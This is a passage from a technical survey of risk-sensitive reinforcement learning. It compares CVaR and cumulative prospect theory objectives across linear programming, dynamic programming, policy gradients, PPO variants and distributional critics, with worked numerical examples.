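In the last two tasks, the quantile method also had the highest CVaR.

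Batches of 20 put the standard gradient at a disadvantage. At α = 0.1, only two trajectories are in the tail, and if the better one sets q̂, the whole update comes from the other. Return capping may also have been at a disadvantage in the maze, because Luo and Delage fixed the cap at the best policy's VaR, the choice that did worst in Mead and colleagues' mazes.

Lunar Lander and pole balancing are easier tests of caution than they appear, because their noise has a mean of zero and avoiding it need not reduce the expected return. Mead and colleagues had added a bonus of 70 for landing on the risky side for this reason. The maze is the only one of the three tasks where caution clearly lowers the average return.

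### Does CPT have the same problem?

Tversky and Kahneman's weight functions are never flat. At their median parameters, the slope is at least about 0.50 for gains and 0.62 for losses, so a better return always has a higher φ, by at least half the difference in utility. A CPT agent can therefore learn from any difference between trajectories. At θ = 0.5 in the two-armed example, the CPT gradient points towards less gambling, whereas the CVaR gradient is zero.

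The steep ends of the curve still cause noise. In the earlier normal example, with returns far above the reference point, linear utility, the gain curve and the exact φ, the variance of one trajectory's contribution is about 13, compared with 2 for the mean and 45 for the 5% CVaR. Roughly two thirds of the CPT variance comes from trajectories more than three standard deviations from the mean, which occur about once in 370 episodes. CPT training uses every trajectory, but a few rare ones dominate the gradient. A small batch will usually contain none of them, so the agent learns little from it about the events that CPT is meant to emphasise.

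Adding a small multiple c of the mean return to the CVaR objective gives every return a positive weight, but the resulting gradient can still point away from the optimum. At θ = 0.5 in the two-armed example, CVaR contributes nothing to the gradient and the mean contributes 0.1c, so the agent learns to gamble more and moves further from the cautious optimum. The CPT gradient is negative at that point because CPT multiplies losses by 2.25. With a loss factor of 1, it would be positive too.

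## Linear and dynamic programming when the model is known

When the designer knows every transition probability and reward, they can train a policy without sampling trajectories, and the flat regions that stall a CVaR gradient no longer matter. A series of linear programs, or one pass of dynamic programming, finds the exact optimum for CVaR, but the state space must include the accumulated reward. CPT has the same linear constraints but a non-linear objective, and practical methods usually find only a local optimum.

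### One decision over many scenarios

A linear program maximises a linear function of its variables subject to linear constraints. The simplest CVaR problem of this kind has a single decision. An investor splits money between assets in shares x and considers N equally likely scenarios. If ρ_i lists the assets' returns in scenario i, the portfolio returns ρ_i·x. The Rockafellar-Uryasev form of CVaR then gives the program

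maximise b − (1/(αN)) Σ s_i

subject to s_i ≥ b − ρ_i·x and s_i ≥ 0 for every i, with x ≥ 0 and shares that sum to 1.

The variables are the shares x, the threshold b and one shortfall s_i per scenario. The objective penalises every s_i, so at the optimum each one equals max(b − ρ_i·x, 0), the smallest value the constraints allow. Solving one program therefore gives both the best portfolio and its threshold.

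Take two assets, four scenarios and α = 50%, so that CVaR is the mean of the two worst returns.

| Scenario | Asset A | Asset B | 40% A and 60% B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 50% CVaR | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.3 |

The solution is the mix in the last column, with b = 0.2. Only scenario 2 has a shortfall, which is 1, so the objective is 0.2 − 1/2 = −0.3.

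The program works because CVaR is concave in the outcomes and the outcomes are linear in the shares. The average of two portfolios therefore has a CVaR at least as high as the average of their CVaRs, so any local optimum is also global.

### One program per threshold

An agent in a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of states, actions and transition probabilities, can change how likely outcomes are but cannot scale them. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, contrast this with finance, where the investor varies the portfolio and the market stays the same.

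Choosing between the assets at random reverses the curvature. If the investor picks asset A with probability 0.4 and asset B otherwise, the 50% CVaR is −1.5, no better than for either asset alone. Randomising can also make CVaR worse. In an example by Křetínský and Meggendorfer, one action pays 5 for certain and the other pays 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Both have a 20% CVaR of 5, but tossing a fair coin between them gives 3.75. As the second section showed, CVaR is convex in the probabilities, so it can have many local maxima.

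For a fixed b, however, the expected shortfall is linear in the probabilities. The designer can therefore solve one linear program for each b and keep the best result. Its variables are visit frequencies, also called occupation measures, which *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2012) uses to turn a related constrained problem into a linear program. Let y_t(s, z, a) be the probability that at step t the agent is in state s with accumulated reward z and takes action a. These frequencies must be non-negative, match the initial distribution at the first step, and satisfy

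Σ over a of y_{t+1}(s′, z′, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · y_t(s, z, a),

where the right-hand sum covers every s, z and a with z + r(s, a) = z′. The equation says that whatever flows into a situation also flows out of it. The probability x(z) of finishing with return z is a sum of these flows, and the program minimises Σ x(z) · max(b − z, 0). Dividing each frequency by the total for its situation gives the policy's action probabilities.

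The two-step problem from the second section is a small test case. The agent first loses 10 with probability 0.04 and otherwise loses nothing. It then chooses between a safe action that gives 0 and a risky action that gives 4 or −2 with equal probability. There are six possible returns. With α = 5%, the six programs give these results.

| b | Smallest expected shortfall | b − shortfall/α |
|---|---|---|
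| −12 | 0 | −12 |
| −10 | 0 | −10 |
| −6 | 0.12 | −8.4 |
| −2 | 0.28 | −7.6 |
| 0 | 0.36 | −7.2 |
| 4 | 3.40 | −64 |

At b = 0, the expected shortfall after a loss of 10 is 10 with the safe action and 9 with the risky one. If nothing has been lost, it is 0 with the safe action and 1 with the risky one. The program therefore selects the risky action only after the loss, which achieves the optimal CVaR of −7.2.

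It is enough to check the possible returns as values of b, because for any fixed policy the objective is piecewise linear in b and bends only at those values. Checking fewer can miss the optimum, because the best value over all policies can have several peaks as a function of b. In the previous section's example, action A always returns −1, while action B returns −5 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise. As b rises, the best value climbs to −1 at b = −1, where A is optimal, then dips to about −1.08 before climbing to −0.1 at b = 0, where B is optimal. A search that started below b = −1 and raised b in small steps until the value fell would choose A.

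### How large the problem becomes

For an MDP with 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and whole-number rewards from 0 to 10, a linear program for the mean return has 8,000 visit frequencies. A linear program for CVaR must also track the accumulated reward, which can take up to 10t + 1 values before step t, counting steps from 0. It therefore has up to 768,000 frequencies and about 192,000 flow equations, and there are up to 201 thresholds to try.

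Dynamic programming avoids repeating the work for each threshold. Instead of the accumulated reward, it tracks the remaining budget c = b − z, as *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs* (2023) does. The smallest expected shortfall then satisfies

V_t(s, c) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{t+1}(s′, c − r(s, a)), with V_H(s, c) = max(c, 0).

Each starting threshold is a different value of c at the first step, so one backward pass covers all 201 thresholds. In the example, the pass fills a table of about 400,000 entries, which an ordinary computer can do easily. The survey *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) describes the linear and dynamic programs as duals of each other.

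The linear program is still useful when the designer has further requirements, because many of them are linear in the visit frequencies. Suppose the designer wants a mean of at least 6 and a 5% CVaR of at least 2 in Křetínský and Meggendorfer's choice between a sure 5 and a gamble for 10. The sure option has a mean of only 5, and the gamble has a CVaR of 0. Choosing the gamble a quarter of the time gives a mean of 6 and a CVaR of 2.5. A constrained CVaR problem can therefore require a randomised policy, although optimising CVaR alone does not.

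Rewards that are not whole numbers make the table larger. If the designer rounds each reward down to a multiple of Δ, the return of an H-step episode falls by at most HΔ, and so does the CVaR of every policy. The best policy for the rounded rewards is therefore within HΔ of the true optimum. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 over 20 steps, Δ must be 0.005, which requires 40,001 budget levels instead of 201. Without rounding, the number of possible sums can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

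### Published algorithms

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, describe an algorithm by Haskell and Jain that discretises the visit frequencies on Bäuerle and Ott's augmented state. The algorithm solves a non-convex problem through a sequence of linear programs and is guaranteed to converge only asymptotically.

Křetínský and Meggendorfer gave an exact, polynomial-time method for the case where the payoff depends only on the first target state the agent reaches. They fix a guess for VaR and write a linear program with two variables for each target state. One is the probability of ending there, and the other is the part of that probability that belongs to the tail of worst outcomes. The tail must include all the probability of ending in targets worth less than the guess, plus as much of the probability of ending in targets worth exactly the guess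 as is needed to bring its total to α. The tail's average payoff is then linear in the variables. The method needs only one program for each possible payoff.

This result also covers rewards accumulated over a fixed number of steps, if each possible total becomes a target state with that payoff. The method is then polynomial in the size of the augmented model, which can be exponentially larger than the original. Křetínský and Meggendorfer also proved that the problem becomes NP-hard when there are several kinds of reward, each with its own CVaR constraint.

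Meggendorfer (2022), in *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path*, removed the fixed number of steps. The agent pays a cost at each step until it reaches a goal, and the objective is the mean of the worst fraction α of total costs. Suppose each step costs 1 and n is the VaR of the total. Then

CVaR = n + (1/α) · E_n,

where E_n is the expected cost still to come after step n, counting finished episodes as zero. Once an episode has passed the VaR, it lies wholly inside the tail, and the agent can follow the ordinary policy that minimises expected cost. It has to keep track of its accumulated cost only up to that point.

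Minimising VaR first and the remaining cost second does not always minimise CVaR, although the formula might suggest that it does. Meggendorfer gives a counterexample at α = 15% in which one of two actions has the better mean and VaR but the worse CVaR. VaR can be exponentially large in the number of states, and an optimal policy may need exponential memory. His linear program and value iteration algorithm both take exponential time in the worst case, although a prototype handled several models of moderate size.

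### Tracking a risk level instead

Chow and colleagues replaced the accumulated reward, whose range depends on the problem, with a risk level y between 0 and 1. Their method starts from a dual form of CVaR, in which an adversary reweights the outcomes to minimise the mean but cannot multiply any probability by more than 1/α. The adversary does best by putting all the weight on the worst fraction α of outcomes.

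Over several steps, the adversary spends this allowance gradually. If it multiplies the probability of moving to s′ by ξ(s′), the risk level there becomes y·ξ(s′). Without discounting, the resulting equation for returns is

V(s, y) = max over a of { r(s, a) + min over ξ of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · ξ(s′) · V(s′, y·ξ(s′)) },

where each ξ(s′) lies between 0 and 1/y and the reweighted probabilities sum to 1. A risk level of 1 leaves the adversary no freedom, so the agent maximises its mean return from there on.

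Chow and colleagues stored V on a grid of risk levels and interpolated y·V linearly between grid points. They derived error bounds for discounted problems and planned paths on a grid with thousands of states. One table appeared to give the optimal policy for every α. The dual form also lets CVaR be interpreted as the expected return when the transition probabilities are wrong in the worst way allowed. The limit applies to the combined error over the whole episode, so the worst case cannot occur at every step.

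Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the equation can give the wrong answer however fine the grid. In their counterexample, α is 50% and the agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 gives a reward of 10. In state 1, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that gives 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 otherwise. The certain reward leads to a CVaR of 0, because the worst half of the episodes all start in state 1. The gamble leads to a CVaR of −14. The best CVaR is therefore 0, but the equation gives 4.

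The error comes from the order of moves. Let ζ be the weight that the adversary puts on state 1. The value of each policy is then

- 10 − 10ζ for the sure option,
- the larger of 10 − 60ζ and 90ζ − 50 for the gamble.

The agent actually commits to a policy before the adversary responds, with ζ = 1 against the sure option and ζ = 0.4 against the gamble. The equation instead lets the agent choose its action after seeing ζ. The adversary's best choice is then ζ = 0.6, where both actions give 4, so nothing in the algorithm rules out the gamble.

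For a fixed policy that ignores the risk level, the order of moves makes no difference, and Hau and colleagues confirmed that the decomposition computes its CVaR correctly. They also found a valid decomposition for VaR, where both steps are maximisations and can be swapped. The finding does not affect methods that track accumulated reward, but it refutes optimality claims in several papers that built on the 2015 algorithm.

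### Why the risk level fails

Godbout and Durand traced the failure to policies whose actions depend on y. The equation can overestimate such a policy's CVaR but never underestimate it. It gives the true CVaR if and only if every history can be assigned a risk level so that the levels reproduce the true worst-case reweighting, obey the rule for splitting the allowance at each step, and lead the policy to the actions it took.

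They demonstrated a conflict between these conditions by adding a third action to state 1 of the counterexample. At α = 50%, the algorithm's policy gambles in state 1 if the risk level is above 0.5 and takes the sure option otherwise. The equation keeps the level at 0.5 in both states, so the agent takes the sure option. But the worst half of its episodes then consists of all those that start in state 1, which requires a risk level of 1 there, and at that level the policy gambles. No assignment of risk levels satisfies both conditions, and the algorithm misses the third action, which is optimal at α = 50%.

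The same problem shows why one table cannot work for every α. The best action in state 1 is the sure option for an initial risk level of 0.25, the third action for 0.5 and the gamble for 0.75. In all three cases, the optimal policy arrives in state 1 with a risk level of 0.5, so a single policy would have to take three different actions in the same augmented state.

Godbout and Durand still consider the bounded grid useful in practice. They leave open whether every history-dependent policy has an error-free risk-level version, and whether a designer can detect the error without evaluating the policy separately.

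Evaluating the resulting policy separately is usually practical, and it also bounds how far the policy can be from optimal. Giving the agent the second move can only help it, so the exact solution of the equation is at least the optimal CVaR. Subtracting the policy's true CVaR from that solution therefore gives an upper bound on the policy's distance from the optimum. In the two-action counterexample, this bound is 4 for the sure option and 18 for the gamble. The sure option is optimal, so its bound of 4 is harmless, but the bound of 18 is a clear warning that the gamble may be far from optimal.

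### Learning the model while acting

If the transition probabilities are unknown but the states are few, the agent can estimate them from experience and solve the augmented problem repeatedly. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) does this with the CVaR-UCBVI algorithm and proves bounds on its regret, which is the gap between the optimal CVaR and the CVaR of the policy the agent used, summed over all K episodes. The algorithm runs the backward pass on the remaining budget and adds a bonus that makes rarely tried actions look better than estimated, so the agent explores them until it has enough evidence to reject them.

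A two-armed example gives a lower bound on regret. Each arm returns 0 if it fails and 1 otherwise. One fails with probability α/2 and the other with probability α/2 + αε, so their CVaRs are 0.5 and 0.5 − ε. Telling them apart takes on the order of 1/(αε²) episodes, the same rate as for estimating CVaR in the fourth section. If ε = 1/√(αK), the agent cannot reliably tell them apart in K episodes. In the worse case, it loses an amount of order ε per episode, so its total regret is of order √(K/α). At α = 5%, this is about 4.5 times the corresponding figure for the mean.

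A learned model uses data more efficiently than the CVaR policy gradient because every transition improves the estimated probabilities, including transitions from the 95% of episodes that end above the threshold. The backward pass also carries the final shortfall penalty to earlier decisions exactly. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) notes that in sample-based training this penalty is a sparse reward, which makes it hard to assign credit to individual actions, and proposes a different Bellman operator to address this.

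Later work extends the augmented problem beyond small tabular MDPs. *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs* studies problems where a few features determine the transition probabilities. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same reduction to a static CVaR objective with rewards that depend on a parameter.

### What changes for CPT

The visit frequencies and their flow equations work for CPT too, because they describe the distribution of the return whatever the objective. As in the derivation of the CPT policy gradient, the gains part of the CPT value is

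Σ (y_k − y_{k−1}) · w⁺(p_k), for k = 1, …, K,

and the losses part has the same form with w⁻ and a minus sign. Each p_k, the probability of a gain with utility at least y_k, is a sum of visit frequencies. The utilities, the loss factor and the reference point affect only the constants, so they do not make the problem harder. All the difficulty comes from the shape of the weight functions.

| Weight functions | Objective in the visit frequencies | Consequence |
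|---|---|---|
| w⁺ concave, w⁻ convex | Concave | One convex program finds the global optimum, which may be randomised |
| w⁺ convex, w⁻ concave | Convex | Some deterministic policy is optimal, but there can be many local optima |
| Inverse-S | Neither | Randomised policies and local optima are both possible |

CVaR belongs to the second row and avoids the difficulty only because its weight function has a single bend, so searching over one threshold is enough. A pessimistic weight function with two bends, such as an average of the 5% and 20% CVaR, requires a search over pairs of thresholds. Each additional bend multiplies the number of programs to solve. An inverse-S curve cannot be represented this way, because part of it bends in the opposite direction.

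A convex-concave procedure can be used in the mixed case. It splits the objective into a concave part and a convex part, then replaces the convex part with its tangent at the current solution. The tangent is linear and never lies above the convex part, so the new objective is concave and never exceeds the true CPT value. The solver maximises this new objective, takes a new tangent at the resulting solution and repeats. The CPT value cannot fall from one round to the next, but the procedure may stop at a local optimum.

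In the two-armed example, the gains term is concave over the whole range of θ. The losses term, with its minus sign, is convex when the probability of losing is below about 0.448 and concave above that. Starting from θ = 0.5, the first three rounds give θ = 0.34, 0.31 and 0.29, approaching the optimum of 0.26. Starting from θ = 1 also gives 0.34 after one round. The procedure does not need a step size, but every round requires solving a convex program on the full augmented state space.

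The same procedure does not help with CVaR in this example. Because CVaR has only a convex part, the procedure amounts to alternating between the best b and the best policy, and the previous section showed that this stops immediately at θ = 0.5. The threshold search succeeds because it also tries b = 0.

For small problems, the designer can instead approximate each weight curve with line segments and use integer variables to record which segment applies at each return. An integer-programming solver then finds the global optimum of the approximation, but its running time can grow exponentially with the number of returns.

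Choosing a portfolio under CPT is also a non-convex problem, but for a different reason. The decision changes the outcomes, so the curvature of the utility function matters, and Tversky and Kahneman's utility is concave for gains and convex for losses. Extra weight on the worst outcomes makes the objective concave in the portfolio, as with CVaR, while extra weight on the best outcomes makes it convex. Lepel and Barakat cite finance among the fields that already use CPT for one-shot decisions.

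### Applying CPT at every step

Nested CPT gives up the static objective to recover a Bellman equation on the original states:

V_t(s) = max over a of C( r(s, a) + V_{t+1}(s′) ),

where C is the CPT value over the random next state s′. The 100-state example then needs a table of only 2,000 values. The maximum should cover random mixtures of actions as well as single actions. In the two-armed problem, which has one step, comparing the arms separately gives a value of 0, while the best mixture gives 0.074.

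Over several steps, nested CPT can reverse the effect of probability weighting. Suppose the agent wins a prize of 1 with probability 0.01, utility is linear and the gain curve has η = 0.61. If the agent must succeed in several equally likely stages to win, the nested value depends on the number of stages.

| Number of stages | Chance of success in each | Nested CPT value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.055 |
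| 2 | 0.10 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.0008 |

The distribution of the return is the same in every row, so the static CPT value is always 0.055. With ten stages, the nested objective weights the prize at less than a tenth of its true probability, because the curve underweights each moderately likely success. A designer who splits one time step into several shorter ones can therefore change the agent's preferences without changing the task. Nested risk measures have the same property. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that they restore dynamic programming but that almost none of them depend only on the distribution of the return.

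Applying the utility function again at each step causes a further distortion. With a loss factor of 2.25, an exponent of 0.88 and the reference point at 0, a certain loss of 1 at the end of a five-step episode has a value of −2.25 at the last step, −4.59 one step earlier and about −24 at the start. A certain gain of 1 keeps its value of 1 throughout. The designer can prevent this by inverting the utility function to convert each CPT value back into units of reward before passing it to the previous step.

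When the model is unknown, Q-learning can estimate the nested value from experience. Ordinary Q-learning stores a value for each state and action, and after each transition moves it towards the reward plus the best value in the next state. For CPT, updating from a single sampled next state would leave out the weights and learn the nested expected utility, as CPT-SPSA does with one return per batch. Q-learning for CPT therefore needs several sampled next states for each update, or a running count of how often each next state has followed each action. Lepel and Barakat cite Borkar and Chandak (2021) and Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2021) among the few earlier works that combine CPT with reinforcement learning.

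## Training neural-network policies on each objective

Tables of exact values are impractical when the state is a camera image or the position of a robot's joints, so the designer usually trains a neural network from sampled episodes. One approach keeps the policy gradient and weights each episode by the rank of its return. Another trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the distribution of future returns, then distorts that prediction. Researchers have tried both approaches on both objectives, but the results have been far better for CVaR and similar pessimistic objectives than for CPT.

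### Credit for single steps

The policy gradients for CPT and CVaR multiply the score of a whole episode by one number, φ(R). In a 1,000-step episode, all 1,000 actions therefore get the same credit or blame, even if only a few of them affected the return. Training for expected return is less noisy because each action gets credit only for the rewards that follow it. This method does not carry over directly to CPT and CVaR because φ(R) is not a sum of rewards.

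The accumulated reward Z_t solves this problem. If the designer replaces the reward at each step with

φ(Z_{t+1}) − φ(Z_t),

the new rewards add up to φ(R) minus a constant. Each action then gets credit only for later changes in φ, and a critic that observes the state, the time step and Z_t can predict those changes. As with return capping, which is the special case φ(x) = min(x, C), the sum is exact only without discounting.

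Because φ changes with the policy, the critic's targets shift during training even if the environment stays the same.

### Reusing a batch

PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch. It weights each action by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old policy, which collected the batch. Once this ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further out no longer improves PPO's objective. However, the ranks and φ are still those of the old policy.

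For CVaR, an outdated threshold is safe in one respect. Let q be the old policy's VaR. By the Rockafellar-Uryasev form, the new policy's CVaR is at least

q − (1/α) E[ max(q − R, 0) ],

with equality for the old policy. Any change that raises the mean of min(R, q) therefore raises CVaR by at least 1/α times as much. PPO only estimates that mean, so an actual update can still make CVaR worse.

CPT with an inverse-S curve has no such guarantee. In the two-armed example at θ = 0.5, the CPT value predicted from the old φ rises from 0.047 to 0.165 if the agent stops gambling, but the true value falls to 0. PPO's limit prevents this overshoot. With a range of 0.8 to 1.2, the update stops at about θ = 0.4, where the CPT value is 0.065. The designer then collects new episodes and estimates φ again.

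### Rank weights in PPO

Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, built a version of PPO for objectives of the form

J(θ) = ∫ u(x) dw(F(x)),

where F is the distribution function of the return, u a utility function and w a weight function. One update has four steps.

1. Run N episodes and sort them by return.
2. Give the i-th worst episode the coefficient w′(i/N) + w′((i − 1)/N), and rescale the coefficients over the batch.
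3. For each action, add up the utilities from that step onwards and subtract the critic's prediction.
4. Multiply the result by the episode's coefficient and make a limited update similar to PPO's.

The general form uses one weight function instead of the CPT value's separate functions for gains and losses. Its third step adds up utilities over time rather than applying the utility function once to the total, as CPT does. The paper leaves the designer to specify how to divide utility among the steps.

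For its CPT experiments, the paper uses both integrals, with a reference point of 10, an exponent of 0.88 and a loss factor of 2.25. It swaps Tversky and Kahneman's shape parameters, using 0.61 for losses and 0.69 for gains. The slope of their weighting curve is infinite at 0 and 1, so an implementation needs a finite substitute for the coefficients of the worst and best episodes.

The more serious difference is that the paper drops every gradient term that combines one episode's utility with another episode's score, arguing that these terms average to zero. Pachal and colleagues made the same mistake.

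A normal distribution shows the effect. The paper also tests a distortion function that Wang proposed in 2000,

w(p) = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) + k ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and a positive k gives more weight to bad outcomes. If returns are normal, the objective is the mean minus k standard deviations. At k = 0.5, its gradient is 1 with respect to the mean and −0.5 with respect to the standard deviation. With the mean return as the baseline, the simplified estimator instead averages 1.25 and −1.125 in large batches. It trades mean against spread as if k were 0.9, so the agent is more cautious than the designer intended.

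The baseline also affects the direction of the update, although the paper claims to prove that it adds no bias. Without a baseline and with a standard deviation of 1, the estimated gradient with respect to the mean return μ is 1.25 − 0.5μ. It has the wrong sign when μ exceeds 2.5. Using φ in place of the rank coefficients avoids both problems.

### Results in Safety Gym

Markowitz and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, where simulated robots move to goals, press buttons or push boxes among randomly placed obstacles. The policy and critic networks each had two hidden layers of 256 units. Each update used 30 episodes of 1,000 steps. Training took 13% longer than with ordinary PPO.

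The paper compares four training objectives on three tasks, with five training runs each. It then scores every policy on all four objectives over 1,000 test episodes per run. The table gives the average CPT values, with mean returns in brackets.

| Training objective | Point robot, goals | Car robot, buttons | Point robot, pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 3.7 (15.6) | 0.5 (11.5) | 1.0 (4.1) |
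| CPT value | 3.3 (15.2) | 1.2 (11.8) | 0.9 (3.9) |
| Wang, k = −0.5 (optimistic) | −0.3 (11.0) | −2.6 (8.7) | −0.2 (3.2) |
| Wang, k = 0.5 (pessimistic) | 5.7 (17.9) | 5.2 (16.7) | 4.5 (9.3) |

The pessimistic agents had higher CPT values than the agents trained on CPT on every task. They also had higher mean returns than the agents trained on the mean. The agents trained on CPT or the mean could have learned the pessimistic policy and achieved the same scores, so the results reflect how well training worked, not which policy is best for each objective.

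Exploration is one likely reason. The policies drew their actions from normal distributions whose spread was also trained. As training succeeds, actions near the centre tend to do better than average, so the spread shrinks and the agent explores less. Extra weight on bad episodes slows or even reverses this shrinkage. Exploration cannot be the whole explanation, because FOCOPS, a competing method, kept its policies more random and still earned less reward.

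The tests also removed the policy's randomness, which can lower the CPT value of a policy that relies on it. The simplified gradient affected every objective except the mean. The experiment therefore shows little about how well a correct CPT gradient would work with these networks.

The evidence for pessimistic weights is stronger. With k = 0.5, the method earned more total reward at a lower safety cost than PPO and a related algorithm, TRPO, in five of six environments. In the sixth, it needed k = 0.25 to do so. A version with a fixed cost limit also earned more reward than three competing methods in every environment tested.

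Earlier, in slides titled *Deep CPT-RL*, Markowitz, Chau and Wang (2021) trained a robot in the usual way to walk through a simulated crowd, then used SPSA to retrain only the top layers of its network to maximise the CPT value. They report fewer poor outcomes and, on average, more progress before a collision. Retraining only the top layers reduces the noise from perturbing many parameters together. For example, a final layer with 256 inputs and two outputs has 514 parameters, so a perturbation estimate is typically about 23 times as long as the true gradient. For a whole network with two hidden layers of 256 units, it is more than 250 times as long.

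### CVaR and quantile versions of PPO

Mead and colleagues' baseline, CVaR-PPO, assigns credit to individual steps, unlike the standard CVaR gradient. But it trains only on the tail of the return distribution, so the designer has to choose between small effective batches and fewer updates. In the road-network task, return capping made 400 updates with 1,000 environment steps each, CVaR-PPO made 200 with 2,000 each, and the standard gradient made 66 with 6,000 each, so all three used about 400,000 steps in total.

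Small batches cause a further difficulty. Four episodes cannot give a useful estimate of the 10% quantile. Jiang, Peng and Hu (2022), in *Quantile-Based Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning*, keep a running estimate q across batches instead. Their algorithm, QPO, maximises VaR and makes two changes after each batch:

q ← q + β · (α − fraction of returns at or below q),

θ ← θ − γ · (average score of the episodes at or below q, counting the others as zero).

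The first line raises q if too few returns lie below it and lowers q if too many do. The second line makes the actions in bad episodes less likely. The step size β must shrink more slowly than γ so that q can keep up with the changing policy. The true VaR gradient also contains the density of the return at q, but this is a positive factor common to all parameters, so leaving it out changes only the length of the step.

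The running estimate can also help when returns take only a few values. At θ = 0.5 in the two-armed example, the 5% VaR is −1 and its gradient is zero. With small steps, q keeps crossing −1 and spends about a ninth of the time at or above it. During that time, the update penalises every loss, so its average direction is −0.1, towards the safe arm.

QPPO, the PPO version, gives every action in an episode an advantage of −1 if the episode's return R is at or below the quantile q, and 0 otherwise. The designer can reuse batches and add a critic. But an episode with a return just below q is penalised as much as one with a far lower return, because VaR does not depend on how far returns fall below q. For CVaR, the penalty for these episodes would have to be (q − R)/α.

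Jiang and colleagues tested the algorithms on three tasks.

| Task | α | Hidden layers | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial task in which the mean is always zero | 0.1 | 2 of 32 units | 10 | QPO and QPPO improved the quantile; REINFORCE and PPO did not |
| Eight stocks with simulated prices | 0.3 | 2 of 64 units | 5 | QPO and QPPO beat REINFORCE; QPPO learned faster |
| Real prices of Dow Jones stocks | 0.3 | 2 of 64 units | 5 | Both beat REINFORCE; QPPO finished slightly behind QPO |

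The learning curves cover at least 800 episodes in the first task and at least 1,500 in the trading tasks. These are small tests, and all the competing algorithms maximise the mean. The paper reports that SPSA could not train its networks at all, which supports the earlier argument that SPSA suits policies with few parameters. The paper's convergence theorem assumes that the quantile is strictly convex in θ. The assumption should be concavity, because the problem is one of maximisation, and a neural-network policy is unlikely to satisfy either condition.

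### Critics that predict the whole distribution

An ordinary critic predicts the mean future return. In *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict any quantile of that return. The network takes a state s and a level τ between 0 and 1, and outputs the τ-quantile Z(s, a, τ) for each action a.

1. Take a transition with reward r and next state s′, and draw several random levels τ and τ′.
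2. For each pair of levels, compute the error δ = r + γZ(s′, a′, τ′) − Z(s, a, τ), where γ is the discount factor and a′ the action the policy would choose next.
3. Weight positive errors by τ and negative errors by 1 − τ, and adjust the network to reduce their total. At τ = 0.05, a prediction that is too high costs 19 times as much as one that is too low by the same amount, which moves the prediction towards the 5% quantile.
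4. To act, draw new levels τ, change each to β(τ), average the predicted quantiles for each action and choose the action with the highest average.

For CVaR, β(τ) = ατ, so the agent averages only the quantiles from the worst fraction α. Every transition trains the network, including those from good episodes. The method does not rank episodes, so it can reuse old data more easily than a policy gradient can.

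Dabney and colleagues tested both a CPT weight function and CVaR on Atari games. The CPT version distorts probabilities but has no utility function, reference point or separate treatment of losses, so it does not optimise the full CPT value. Choosing actions greedily also rules out randomised policies, which may be needed to maximise that value.

The paper states that the average in step 4 equals the integral of the quantile function with respect to β, but the correct function is the inverse of β. A designer who copies the formula for CPT must therefore set β to the inverse of the weight curve. With Tversky and Kahneman's loss curve, the worst 5% of outcomes should have a weight of 11%. Using the curve itself as β gives them only 1.4%, so the agent would underweight the rare events that CPT is meant to emphasise. The Atari results show the effect of CPT weighting only if the code used the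 inverse.

### Why greedy choices miss the static objective

The critic in step 4 predicts only future rewards, so the agent applies CVaR separately in each state without counting the rewards it has already earned. This does not maximise the static CVaR of the whole return, as the two-step problem from the second section shows. In that problem, the agent may lose 10 before it chooses between a safe 0 and a gamble for 4 or −2.

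At the second step, the 5% CVaR of the future return is 0 for the safe action and −2 for the risky one. A greedy agent with a perfect critic therefore always takes the safe action, and its static CVaR is −8, compared with −7.2 for the best policy. It even does worse than a risk-neutral agent, which always takes the risky action and has a CVaR of −7.6.

Lim and Malik identified this mismatch in 2022 and proposed a threshold that changes as the agent collects rewards, like the remaining budget in the previous section. With a starting threshold of 0, this method gives the optimal policy in the two-step problem.

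According to *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023), Lim and Malik proved that the optimal CVaR policy is a fixed point of their update, but not that training converges to it. Their method also computes its threshold from the learned distribution, so prediction errors can change the policy. Mead and colleagues note that the method did poorly compared with policy gradients in later tests.

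A distributional critic can still predict the returns of a fixed policy correctly, because the return distribution satisfies a Bellman equation. The mismatch comes from choosing actions by a separate tail calculation in each state. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) avoids this mismatch by applying static CVaR to the distribution of the total discounted cost. *Beyond CVaR* also uses a static objective, but for a wider family of pessimistic measures.

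Other recent critics still assess risk at each step. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a critic to predict the distribution of future safety costs for each state and action, then averages the worst quantiles of that distribution. This penalises actions with a small chance of a high future cost, but it does not optimise performance in the worst fraction of whole episodes.

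Foo and co-authors (2023) combined a CPT objective for the policy with truncated quantile critics and applied the method to trading. These critics discard their highest predicted quantiles to counter overestimation. If the CPT value is computed from the remaining quantiles, it leaves out some of the rare large gains that CPT should overweight.

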